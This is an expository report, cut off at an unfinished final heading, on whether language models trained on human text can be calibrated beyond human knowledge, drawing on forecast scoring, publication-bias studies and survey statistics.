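# Can models trained on human text be calibrated beyond the edge of human knowledge?

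## What calibration means and where human knowledge stops

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. People wrote most of that text, and they write down only part of what is true and part of what they have tried. Developers then turn this base model into an assistant through post-training. The assistant will answer almost any question, including those that its training text barely covers and those that nobody has settled, such as whether an untested drug works. Users need a way to tell how much to trust such an answer. One way is to attach a probability to each answer and compare the probabilities with what turns out to be true.

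A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability are true, and likewise for every other probability. Meteorologists tested rain forecasts this way long before anyone tested language models, and experienced forecasters did well, as the statistician Dawid noted in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Dawid also pointed out that the test is easy to pass. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days can pass by saying 30% every morning. This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones, whatever the size of those probabilities. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the same case for a language model. If a model attaches 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't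 help identify the wrong answers.

### Scoring a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster gives each claim a probability p, and let y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)². Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. A tester sorts the claims into groups with similar probabilities, finds the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of claims that were true, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a random true claim has a higher probability than a random false one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Halving every probability would not change the AUROC.

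Suppose 20 of 100 hypotheses are true. The base rate, meaning the share of claims of a given kind that are true, is then 20%. Forecaster A knows only the base rate and assigns every hypothesis a probability of 20%. Forecaster B can tell every true hypothesis from every false one but assigns probabilities that are far too high, 90% to the true ones and 60% to the false ones. Forecaster C can't tell them apart any better than A and also has the wrong base rate, perhaps learned from reports in which 70% of hypotheses turned out to be true.

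| Forecaster | Says of the 20 true | Says of the 80 false | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| B | 90% | 60% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.29 |
| C | 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

A's Brier score is 0.16, the average of 20 squared errors of 0.64 and 80 of 0.04. B's is 0.29, the average of 20 of 0.01 and 80 of 0.36. Lower is better, so A scores better despite knowing nothing about any single hypothesis, while B has ranked every true hypothesis above every false one. Which forecaster is more useful depends on the decision. A laboratory with money for 20 experiments would do better with B, whose top 20 hypotheses are all true. With A's forecasts it would have to pick at random and would find four true ones on average. Someone offered even odds on each hypothesis would do better to follow A and decline every bet, because following B would mean taking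 all 100 bets and losing 80.

Language models have made B's mistake in a simulated market. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, which made their choices worse.

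*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) uses an old decomposition of the Brier score into the sum of a calibration score (the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often claims given that probability were true) and a refinement score (the variation in outcomes among claims that share a stated probability). A's 0.16 is all refinement, and B's 0.29 is all calibration. Once the outcomes are known, relabelling every 90% as 100% and every 60% as 0% reduces B's score to zero. No relabelling helps A, because A gave true and false hypotheses the same probability.

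A forecaster can be calibrated without having expertise. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who may randomise can bring stated probabilities and observed frequencies arbitrarily close together on any sequence of events. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

Repairs of this sort need feedback, though. The simplest procedure in *Calibeating* replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number, so it needs a record of those occasions. Without outcomes, the forecaster has to get the base rate from somewhere else, and a language model working from memory has only its training text. A model could therefore end up as forecaster C. Researchers publish positive results more readily than null ones (publication bias), so a model could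 learn an inflated base rate from a literature that contains no false statements. A high AUROC is no evidence either way about whether a text-trained model has the right base rate for claims that the text does not settle.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a real forecaster somewhat like B. They had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometric analysis and then attempt them. On the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time or the roughly 0.09 by saying 10% every time. The estimates were still informative about which problems it would solve, with an AUROC of 0.714. Some of the overconfidence may come from the design, since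 the model had picked only problems that it put at 50% or better, which favours problems it overrated.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best in expectation by reporting its true belief. If the belief is q and the reported probability is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest at p = q. Developers can therefore use it as a training reward. ECE gives no such incentive, because a forecaster that knows more than the base rate can still report the base rate every time without worsening its score.

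ECE also depends on how the tester divides the predictions into groups, so figures from different studies are only roughly comparable. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*) plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width groups, and got three drastically different plots. Khaitan and colleagues used five fixed bands, and the top one contained a single problem.

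### Three ways to read a model's confidence

A language model has several numbers that could be treated as its confidence, and they can differ. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 methods for extracting such a number and sorts them into three families: token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, and a number the model states when asked.

The network's raw output is a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question with lettered options, the probability of the token "B" serves as the confidence that B is right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found large base models well calibrated in this format. Confidence in a free-form answer is harder to measure because the model spreads its probability over different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

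Sampling avoids the wording problem. The tester asks the model the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers per question from models of many sizes. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated on both trivia and mathematics, even small models that got many answers wrong. Post-trained models were often overconfident, and step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration on the mathematics questions. The result also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, improved both calibration and discrimination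 by tuning the temperature on questions with known answers.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers measures how consistently it gives an answer, not whether the answer is right. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave two models 100 trivia questions and drew three extra answers to each. One model got nine questions wrong, and on four of those all three extra answers agreed with the wrong one. The other got eight wrong, and this happened on two of them. If a misconception is common in the training text, more samples will mostly repeat it.

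Asking for confidence as a number did better in the same test, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. These figures are rough because there were so few errors, and rewording the request in an equivalent way moved the stated number by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. The AUROCs for stated confidence are also well above the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues give as typical in their review of factual question answering across methods and models, and popular trivia is about the best-covered subject a tester could choose. Yona and colleagues also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, and found that cutting its error rate from 25% to 5% by declining doubtful questions meant losing 52% of its correct answers.

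The scale of confidence scores is less reliable than their order. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates stated confidence and agreement between samples by AUROC alone, because stated confidence is often mis-scaled and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values. This is a sensible way to compare signals, but it leaves open whether the scores can be used as probabilities.

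### Four kinds of question at the frontier

A model's calibration depends on the set of questions it is asked. A model can be well calibrated on trivia and poorly calibrated on rare diseases, and testing it only on trivia would not reveal the problem. This report focuses on where questions lie relative to the knowledge frontier, which separates questions whose answers are in human text from those whose answers are not, or not yet.

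Rare facts lie just inside the edge of human knowledge. Yona and colleagues give the example of the U.S. television station on which the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debuted. Somebody wrote the answer down, perhaps only once, so a tester can look it up, but the model may not have retained it.

Results published after a model's training text was collected are known to people but not to the model. They make good test material because the answers are available and the model cannot have memorised them, unless an early version leaked into the training data. A model can still give useful information about such results. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline to answer when they should, accepts an approximate answer to a time-sensitive question if the model adds a warning about its cutoff.

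Nobody knows the outcome of a future event when it is forecast. Many future events belong to a class with a long history, such as elections or rainy days, so human text provides a base rate for them but not the outcome.

Then there are questions that nobody has answered, such as open conjectures and untested hypotheses. Nobody knows when they will be resolved, and the once-open questions that people have already answered may be a poor guide to the rest. It is also hard to be sure which questions are still open. Khaitan and colleagues found that five of the problems their model had listed as open already had published solutions. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) filtered some three million unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange websites down to 500, but they acknowledge that someone may have solved a few of them elsewhere.

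Confidence that a claim is true can differ from confidence in being able to solve the problem, especially for these unanswered questions. A mathematician may be 99% sure that a conjecture is true and give herself a 1% chance of proving it. Kadavath and colleagues separated the two for language models. They define P(True) as the probability that a given answer is correct, which they describe as a question about the world, judged "according to humans", and P(IK), for "I know", as the probability that the model itself will answer correctly. Beyond the edge of human knowledge, people have not yet reached the verdict that P(True) relies on, but it still makes sense to forecast whether the model will succeed.

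In the geometric-analysis forecasts, the model was predicting its own success, and a proof and a counterexample both counted as success. Its poor forecasts therefore aren't evidence of whether it can tell true conjectures from false ones. Barkan and colleagues also asked for estimates before each attempt, on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed.

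### Scoring without an answer key

A tester can check any forecast with a clear deadline just by waiting, though the model may be obsolete by then. Checking an untested hypothesis requires an experiment. Experiments cost money, and researchers choose which ones to run, so the hypotheses that get tested are unlikely to be a random sample of all hypotheses. The tester also needs many claims. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns a 70% probability to each of 20 independent claims, the share that come true will still typically differ from 70% by about ten percentage points.

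Mathematics has a stricter check in Lean, a proof assistant. This software accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so it can certify an answer that nobody knew beforehand. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) is a test built from 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, each stated formally in Lean. The weak point is the translation into Lean. Two of the answers that Khaitan and colleagues collected were correct for the problem as written but exploited a missing condition, and the team did not count them as solutions.

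In formal proof, the two kinds of forecast also differ in when they can be scored. A model's forecast of whether it can prove a conjecture can be scored after every attempt, because an attempt that ends without a proof counts as a failure. But a failed attempt doesn't show whether the conjecture is true, so forecasts of truth can be scored only on the conjectures that somebody settles, which are presumably the easier ones.

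When the right answer won't be known soon, researchers can still partly check a model's answers. Nie and colleagues had models examine candidate answers to their unsolved questions, to rule out wrong ones before human experts looked at the rest. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested whether a model's forecasts were consistent with each other. A model that gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, however the team performs. GPT-4, the strongest language model in that study, often failed such checks. Passing them would have proved much less, because consistent probabilities can still rest on the wrong base rate.

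## What the published record leaves out

In 1959 the statistician Theodore Sterling pointed out that psychology journals rarely printed anything but positive results, meaning results that support the author's hypothesis. Later counts showed the same pattern. Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, contrasts these counts with the long-standing finding that psychology studies tend to have low statistical power. Power is the chance that a study of a real effect gives a statistically significant result, usually one that would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. Studies with low power should often miss real effects and give null results, so if null results rarely appear in print, many must be going unpublished.

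In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called the place where unpublished studies end up the "file drawer." In his worst case, no hypothesis in a field is true, the journals hold the 5% of studies that reached significance by luck, and the file drawers hold the other 95%. The journals would then contain only significant results, and so would a language model's training text. To measure this selection directly, a researcher needs a list of studies made before anyone knew the results.

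### Counting the studies in the drawer

Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme with US government funding, runs survey experiments for researchers chosen by open competition. Its archive lists the experiments whether or not their results were published. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) traced 221 of them, run between 2002 and 2012, by searching for papers and writing to the researchers when they found none. They called a result strong if it supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses and null if it supported few or none. Of the 91 studies with strong results, 56 (62%) were published, compared with 10 of the 48 with null results (21%), so strong results were about three times as likely to be published. Mixed results fell in between, at 49%.

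Journal editors had little to do with the gap in publication between null and strong results. Researchers never wrote up 31 of the 48 null studies, compared with four of the 91 strong ones. Once written up, null and strong results were published at similar rates (10 of 17 and 56 of 87). Franco and colleagues had detailed replies from 26 researchers who had abandoned a null result. Fifteen thought it had no prospect of publication, and nine had moved on to other work. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses using smaller, less representative samples, so the literature contains those weaker studies but not the better ones that contradict them.

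TESS studies pass peer review before they run and must have adequate statistical power, so their authors had more reason than most to publish a null result. A ratio of 3 is therefore probably low for social science in general. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025), in *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, followed later TESS projects and found that there were still authors who did not write up insignificant results, but this happened substantially less often than before.

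The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an even better list for drug trials. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register its trials with the FDA in advance, then report the results by the methods it specified and hand over the raw data. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of these were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were not published, 11 were published as if they had been positive, and three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. As a result, 94% of the published trials (48 of 51) appeared positive, while the FDA judged only 51% of all the trials (38 of 74) positive.

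The selection ratio here depends on what counts as publication. If any article counts, 97% of the positive trials were published, compared with 39% of the rest, a ratio of 2.5. If only articles that agreed with the FDA count, the ratio is about 12. Nine of the 11 misleading articles omitted the nonsignificant main outcome, and the other two played it down. Those articles put the wrong result in the literature, which is worse for a reader than if the trials had not been published.

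The drugs' average advantage over placebo, measured in standard deviations, was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals. In the FDA's data, the published trials averaged 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. So of the 0.10 inflation, roughly 0.06 came from leaving out the unpublished trials and 0.04 from the way the articles reported the published ones.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs in a paper with the same title, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published accurately, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the update's slightly different count. The inflation in apparent efficacy fell from 0.10 to 0.05. In the meantime, journals had begun to require advance registration, and a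 2007 law had made registration and reporting compulsory, which probably explains much of the change. But the sample is small, and one drug, vilazodone, accounts for five of the six unpublished trials.

Journals can also remove part of the filter by using registered reports, for which reviewers judge the question and method, and the journal decides whether to publish before there are any results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology and found positive results for 44%, compared with 96% in 152 ordinary papers. If both groups had tested equally promising hypotheses equally well, positive results would have had to be about 30 times as likely as negative ones to be published in the ordinary papers. But the groups may have differed, since authors choose the format and may prefer registered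 reports for their riskier ideas.

### One discipline, 100,000 articles

Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, tried to measure the filter against null results across all of political science. They gave GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, the full texts of 101,475 articles published in 156 journals from 2010 to 2024, and had it record what kind of results each abstract reported. The model missed less than trained graduate students did when checked against several hundred articles with agreed answers. Among the abstracts of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% reported at least one significant result, 18% reported at least one null result, and only 1.7% reported null results alone.

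That would be unremarkable if nearly every test in political science succeeded, so Briggs and colleagues worked out how many ought to fail. They assumed that 75% of the hypotheses are true, which they consider generous. They took average power to be 25%, an estimate from earlier work, and gave a test of a false hypothesis the usual 5% chance of reaching significance. The chance that a test comes out null is then

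1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80.

Suppose that each study makes five independent tests, any of which could feature in the abstract. All five are null in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of studies, so out of 1,000 studies, about 670 have a significant result and 330 do not. The model assumes that all 670 are published. Null-only abstracts make up about 1.8% of published abstracts that report any result, which implies that only about 12 of the 330 null studies were published. That is just under 4%, so a study with a significant result is about 26 times as likely to be published as one without. An individual null result has about a 0.8% chance of appearing in an abstract if everything else in its study was null, and about a 5% chance if something was significant. Under the model's assumption that significant results always appear, the corresponding ratios are roughly 125 and 20. These ratios are the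 basis for the paper's conclusion that significant results are one to two orders of magnitude more likely than null results to enter the record.

The ratio for whole studies is less robust than that conclusion suggests, because it depends on how many tests each study runs. With one test per study, the same formula gives a ratio above 200. With ten independent tests, each with a 70% chance of a null result, only 3% of studies would have only null results, and more than half of those would have to be published to produce the observed share. Briggs and colleagues find that even then a single null result has less than a 10% chance of publication, but a study with ten null results has ten chances. In that case, most of the selection happens inside papers, as authors leave null results out of their abstracts. This matters for a language model because a null result missing from the abstract may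 still appear in a table later in the paper, and so in the training text, while a study that nobody wrote up is absent from it.

The share of abstracts reporting only null results barely changed, from 1.8% in 2010–2014 to 1.7% in 2020–2024, although far more authors were sharing their data and preregistering (publicly recording their plans in advance) by the end. The share was higher among preregistered studies, at 6.3%, and in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, at 13%. Researchers who preregister may simply be the ones who were already willing to report a null result.

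### From missing results to inflated effects

Selective publication distorts the base rate because the odds of a positive result in print are the odds among all studies multiplied by the selection ratio. If 20% of studies come out positive (odds of 1 to 4), a ratio of 3 raises the published share to 43%, a ratio of 10 to 71% and a ratio of 30 to 88%. Forecaster C, who expected 70% of hypotheses to be true when only 20% were, could have got that estimate from a literature with a selection ratio of about 10.

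Selection also exaggerates effects, even if every study is conducted honestly. Suppose a treatment has a true effect of 1 unit and each study of it has a standard error of 1 unit, so chance typically shifts its estimate by about that much. The estimates scatter around 1, but only those above 1.96 or below -1.96 are statistically significant. If journals print only significant results, the published average is about 2.5. If they also print a tenth of the others, it is about 1.9. An effect that is large compared with the standard error is exaggerated much less, because nearly every study of it is significant.

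Most fields have no register of unpublished work, but Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, showed how to estimate the filter without one. One of their methods uses replications. If a second team repeats an experiment in the same way, on a new sample of the same size from the same population, the two results differ only by chance. Without a filter, pairs with a significant original and an insignificant repeat should therefore be as common as the reverse. In a filtered literature they are more common, and the ratio between the two counts is the selection ratio. This works only if the filter acts on the original result alone, so the second team must publish whatever it finds. If the sample sizes differ, the method also requires normally distributed errors of known size.

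Their other method needs no replications and compares small studies with large ones. If both groups cover the same mix of true effects, the estimates from small studies should look like a noisier version of those from large studies. Selective publication leaves a gap where the insignificant results should be. The assumption that the mix is the same is the method's main weakness, because a careful researcher who expects a small effect plans a large study, and study size and true effect are then no longer independent. Both methods recover only relative chances of publication, so neither gives the number of unpublished studies.

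For 18 laboratory experiments in economics, the replication method estimated that insignificant results were 2.9% as likely to be published as significant ones, which makes significant results about 34 times as likely to be published. The comparison by study size gave 3.8%, or about 26 times. For 73 psychology studies, the ratio was also above 30. These figures are rough. The standard error on the 2.9% is 2.7 percentage points, and the economics replicators had picked the most important significant finding in each paper, so the estimate mixes the chance of publication with the chance of selection for replication. Publication bias also varies by subject. Results showing that minimum wages significantly reduce employment were only about three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. In research on mass deworming of children, insignificant results seemed, if anything, more likely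 to be published than significant ones, although the data were also compatible with no difference.

Given a selection ratio, Andrews and Kasy can correct a single published estimate. They calculate how published results would be distributed for each possible true effect, then choose the effect for which the estimate would be the median. This correction greatly shrinks an estimate just past the significance threshold but barely changes one five standard errors from zero. In the 18 economics experiments, it raised the number of 95% confidence intervals that included zero from two to 12. Their proof assumes that every possible result has some chance of publication, the same condition (overlap) that limits weighting in survey statistics.

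The correction also assumes that researchers choose which results to submit but don't otherwise manipulate them. Researchers sometimes rework an analysis until it reaches significance, which is called p-hacking. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, added this to the same model. Rerunning a whole experiment until it succeeds always makes the average published effect more biased. Small adjustments, such as moving the cut-off for outliers, increase the bias when selection is weak. When selection is strong, they reduce it, because an estimate pushed just over the significance threshold is smaller than most other published estimates and lowers the average. They estimate that p-hacking may have removed up to 54% of the bias in research on behavioural nudges, and that it added 27% in research on development aid and growth. These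 results don't justify p-hacking, which can add false positives even when it makes the average more accurate.

| Literature | How researchers got the ratio | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|
| TESS experiments (Franco and colleagues) | Count of known studies | 3 |
| Antidepressant trials, any publication (Turner and colleagues) | Count of known trials | 2.5 |
| Antidepressant trials, accurate publication (Turner and colleagues) | Count of known trials | 12 |
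| Minimum wages (Andrews and Kasy) | Comparison by study size | 3 |
| Economics experiments (Andrews and Kasy) | Replications; comparison by study size | 34; 26 |
| Political science, whole studies (Briggs and colleagues) | Null-only share and assumed power, five tests per study | 26 |

The counts are the most trustworthy evidence, and they give ratios of 2.5 to 3 for publication in any form. The higher figures depend on stronger assumptions and partly measure which results authors present as their main finding rather than which get published. Ratios around 30 are plausible for much of social science, but nobody has confirmed one by examining unpublished results.

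### The null result gap

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) applies this research to AI systems that propose and assess hypotheses from published papers. It defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or that replicate. For psychology, this is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 0.36 is the success rate of the Open Science Collaboration, which repeated 100 psychology studies and reported in 2015. The paper also gives gaps of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and treats all three as order-of-magnitude estimates.

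The subtraction compares a supposition about psychology as a whole (0.92) with a result from studies in three journals (0.36). This mismatch probably matters little, since using the 96% that Scheel, Schijen and Lakens counted would only raise the gap to 0.60. A bigger problem is that a replication can fail even when the hypothesis is true. Andrews and Kasy show that, with no publication bias, the share of significant results that replicate can lie anywhere between 2.5% and nearly 100%, depending on the true effects. If every effect in psychology were real and every replication had 36% power, about 36% of replications would succeed and the gap would still be about 0.56.

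Both terms in the gap describe published hypotheses, so despite its name, the gap does not measure missing null results either. In mathematics, for example, nearly all published theorems are true, and Chauhan names parts of mathematics among the fields where the gap may be much smaller. But mathematicians seldom publish their failed attempts at a proof, so a reader of the journals learns little about how often such attempts fail. Readers can use the gap to decide how far to discount a published claim, but they need the selection ratio to learn the base rate for untested claims.

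Chauhan then argues that an AI system would amplify the gap. He or she assigns a factor to each of three stages at which the system might favour positive evidence. The factors are 1.4 for retrieving papers, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for automated review, which multiply to 2.18. Nobody has measured these factors in a working system. Chauhan offers them as cautious values suggested by related findings, and bases the one for retrieval on the TESS study, which examined authors, not search. With 1.1 at every stage the product is still 1.33, which Chauhan takes as a sign of robustness. However, the definition requires every factor to be at least 1, so no choice of numbers could have shown a reduction. A system that searched trial registers for failures might well need a factor below 1. Applied to psychology, the calculation gives 0.56 × 2.18 = 1.22, although the difference between two shares cannot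 exceed 1. Chauhan presents this as an index, not a probability, and calls for direct measurement. Until that is done, the 2.18 is only an illustration. Experiments can test whether language models take on the bias of their training text in the first place.

### What nobody writes down

The file drawer of unpublished studies includes only those that somebody ran. TESS has accepted about 23% of proposals since 2010, and its archive has no results for the rest. Much everyday failure never becomes a study. A chemist who tries three solvents without success and changes the plan has nothing to submit, and may not write down the reason for the change.

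Some knowledge is missing because its owners can't easily put it into words. An experienced technician can tell from the look of a cell culture that something is wrong, and researchers writing a methods section usually assume the reader has that skill. A model could therefore learn a protocol perfectly from text and still misjudge how likely a newcomer is to make it work. Companies also withhold knowledge deliberately. A patent requires disclosure, but a trade secret is legally protected only while it stays secret, so a company has good reason not to publish its process settings and failed compounds. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate a selection ratio for either kind of knowledge, since there is no list of attempts to start from.

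Researchers also write far more about some places than others. In Briggs and colleagues' data, the United States features in 3.8 times as many political science articles as India, although India has 4.3 times as many people.

Even a good record of failures may be unavailable for training. For the eight older antidepressants, Turner et al. used paper copies of FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The FDA had the negative trials on file the whole time, but a model trained on the journals would not have had access to them.

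Failures are easiest to find in fields that routinely record every outcome. Weather services can check each forecast against the next day's weather, election results include the losers, and air accident investigators publish reports on crashes. Chauhan suggests that engineering fields with a strong testing culture may also keep a fairer record than psychology or drug research. The record of clinical trials has become more complete since registration became compulsory, but a legal duty to report does little without enforcement. According to Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, the US government had left more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law uncollected.

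## What survey statistics says about learning from a selected sample

Training a language model on published results is much like polling voters who decide for themselves whether to answer. Those who answer may differ from those who don't, so their answers may not represent all voters. Statisticians have studied this problem for about a century. They can say how large the error is, when weighting removes it, and what a reader can still conclude when no weighting will work.

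### An exact formula for the error

An agency asked the statistician Xiao-Li Meng which it should trust more, a 5% survey sample or administrative records covering 80% of the population. Meng uses a short piece of algebra to answer the question in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018).

Let Y be the value of interest for each member of a population, say 1 for a voter who supports a candidate and 0 for one who doesn't. Let R be 1 for members in the sample and 0 for everyone else. The average of R is then f, the share of the population in the sample. Only members with R = 1 contribute to the sample average, so it equals the population average of R × Y, divided by f. Subtracting the true average of Y gives

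error = (average of RY − f × average of Y) / f.

The part in brackets is the covariance of R and Y, which equals their correlation, ρ, times their two standard deviations. R is 1 with frequency f and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). With σ for the standard deviation of Y,

error = ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ / f = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is positive if members with high values are more likely to be in the sample. The middle factor depends only on the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ measures how much the values vary across the population. The formula holds however the sample was collected, provided the recorded values are correct.

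Random sampling works well because it keeps ρ tiny. In a random sample from N people, ρ is typically about 1/√N, or 0.00007 for the 231.6 million Americans who were eligible to vote in 2016. This decrease in ρ offsets the size of the population, so pollsters can usually ignore how big a country is. When people select themselves, ρ need not shrink as the population grows. For a given ρ, the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size grows with the square root of the population.

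By Meng's rough guess, the polls in the last weeks before the 2016 election reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or some 2.3 million people. A comparison of a large online survey with the official results put ρ at about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump. If half of all voters support Trump, this corresponds to a response rate of 0.95% among his supporters and 1.05% among everyone else. The error is then

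−0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 = −0.025,

so the polls would put Trump 2.5 percentage points too low. A random sample of 400 people has a typical error of the same size (0.5/√400 = 0.025). The 2.3 million respondents are therefore worth about 400 random ones, yet a pollster who treated them as a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.1 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

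Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it has R = 1. Meng needed the election result to calculate it. Before an election, a statistician can at best borrow a plausible value from a similar survey whose error later became known.

Size does help once a dataset approaches the whole population. Meng compares records covering 80% of a population with a 1% survey that 60% of people answer. The records give the better estimate as long as their ρ is less than about 26 times the survey's. If the records cover only half the population, the limit falls to 13 times.

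### Surveys that got the level wrong

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys from 2021 with the vaccination count from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which offered a rare chance to check surveys against a good benchmark. A survey of Facebook users by the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University drew about 250,000 responses a week, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey about 75,000 per wave, and a poll by Axios and Ipsos about 1,000. By mid-May the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, Household Pulse by 14 and Axios–Ipsos by 4. In April, the estimate from a week of Facebook responses was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

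All three surveys used weights, which make answers from under-represented groups count for more. The Facebook survey left education and race out of its weights, which explains part of its error. Household Pulse included both. In late March, 14% of its respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of adults, and its weights closed that gap. Its estimate was still 14 points too high. Such weights assume that, within each group, the people who answer resemble the people who don't, and here they probably didn't.

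Recruitment mattered more. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only the Facebook survey's variables, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high in the same period. A small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys they checked also missed the benchmark. The error also varies, so an analyst can't correct it by subtracting a constant. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates and found that most were too high, but seven of the eight earliest were too low.

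In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who run the Facebook survey, replied to an earlier draft of the American paper. They agree that the survey overestimated vaccination, but object that Meng's measure suits only estimates of a population average, while they designed the survey to detect changes and compare places. A random sample of 10 or 20 people could not rank the 50 states by vaccination rate. They calculated that ranking the states as accurately as the survey did would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people on 27 March, one of the survey's worst dates, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer.

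They also showed that ρ can rise while everyone's willingness to respond stays the same. Suppose half the population answers the survey at a rate of 2% and the other half at 0.5%. If 20% of the first group and 10% of the second have had a dose, the true rate is 15% and the survey gives 18%. Later, at 80% and 40%, the true rate is 60% and the survey gives 72%. The error has grown from 3 points to 12 because the gap in vaccination between the two groups has grown from 10 points to 40. False answers can also inflate the measured ρ. The Axios–Ipsos question let unvaccinated people answer that they knew someone who had received the vaccine, which may have made it easier to admit that they hadn't received it themselves. Reinhart and Tibshirani offer this only as one possible explanation.

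*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) measured how the accuracy of a Facebook survey depended on what it was used to estimate. In the median week, its estimate of the American vaccination rate was as accurate as one from a random sample of 15 people, but its estimate of the change since the previous week was as accurate as one from a random sample of about 10,000. In India the figures were 2 and about 1,900. Bradley and colleagues had found that the survey exaggerated the rise over several months. Both findings can be true because the survey typically overstated the weekly American change by 0.7 percentage points, which would add up to about 10 points over 14 weeks.

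Estimates from a selected sample can therefore rank cases roughly correctly while being far too high or too low overall. A model that learns from such a sample would then have good discrimination but poor calibration.

### One thousand hypotheses

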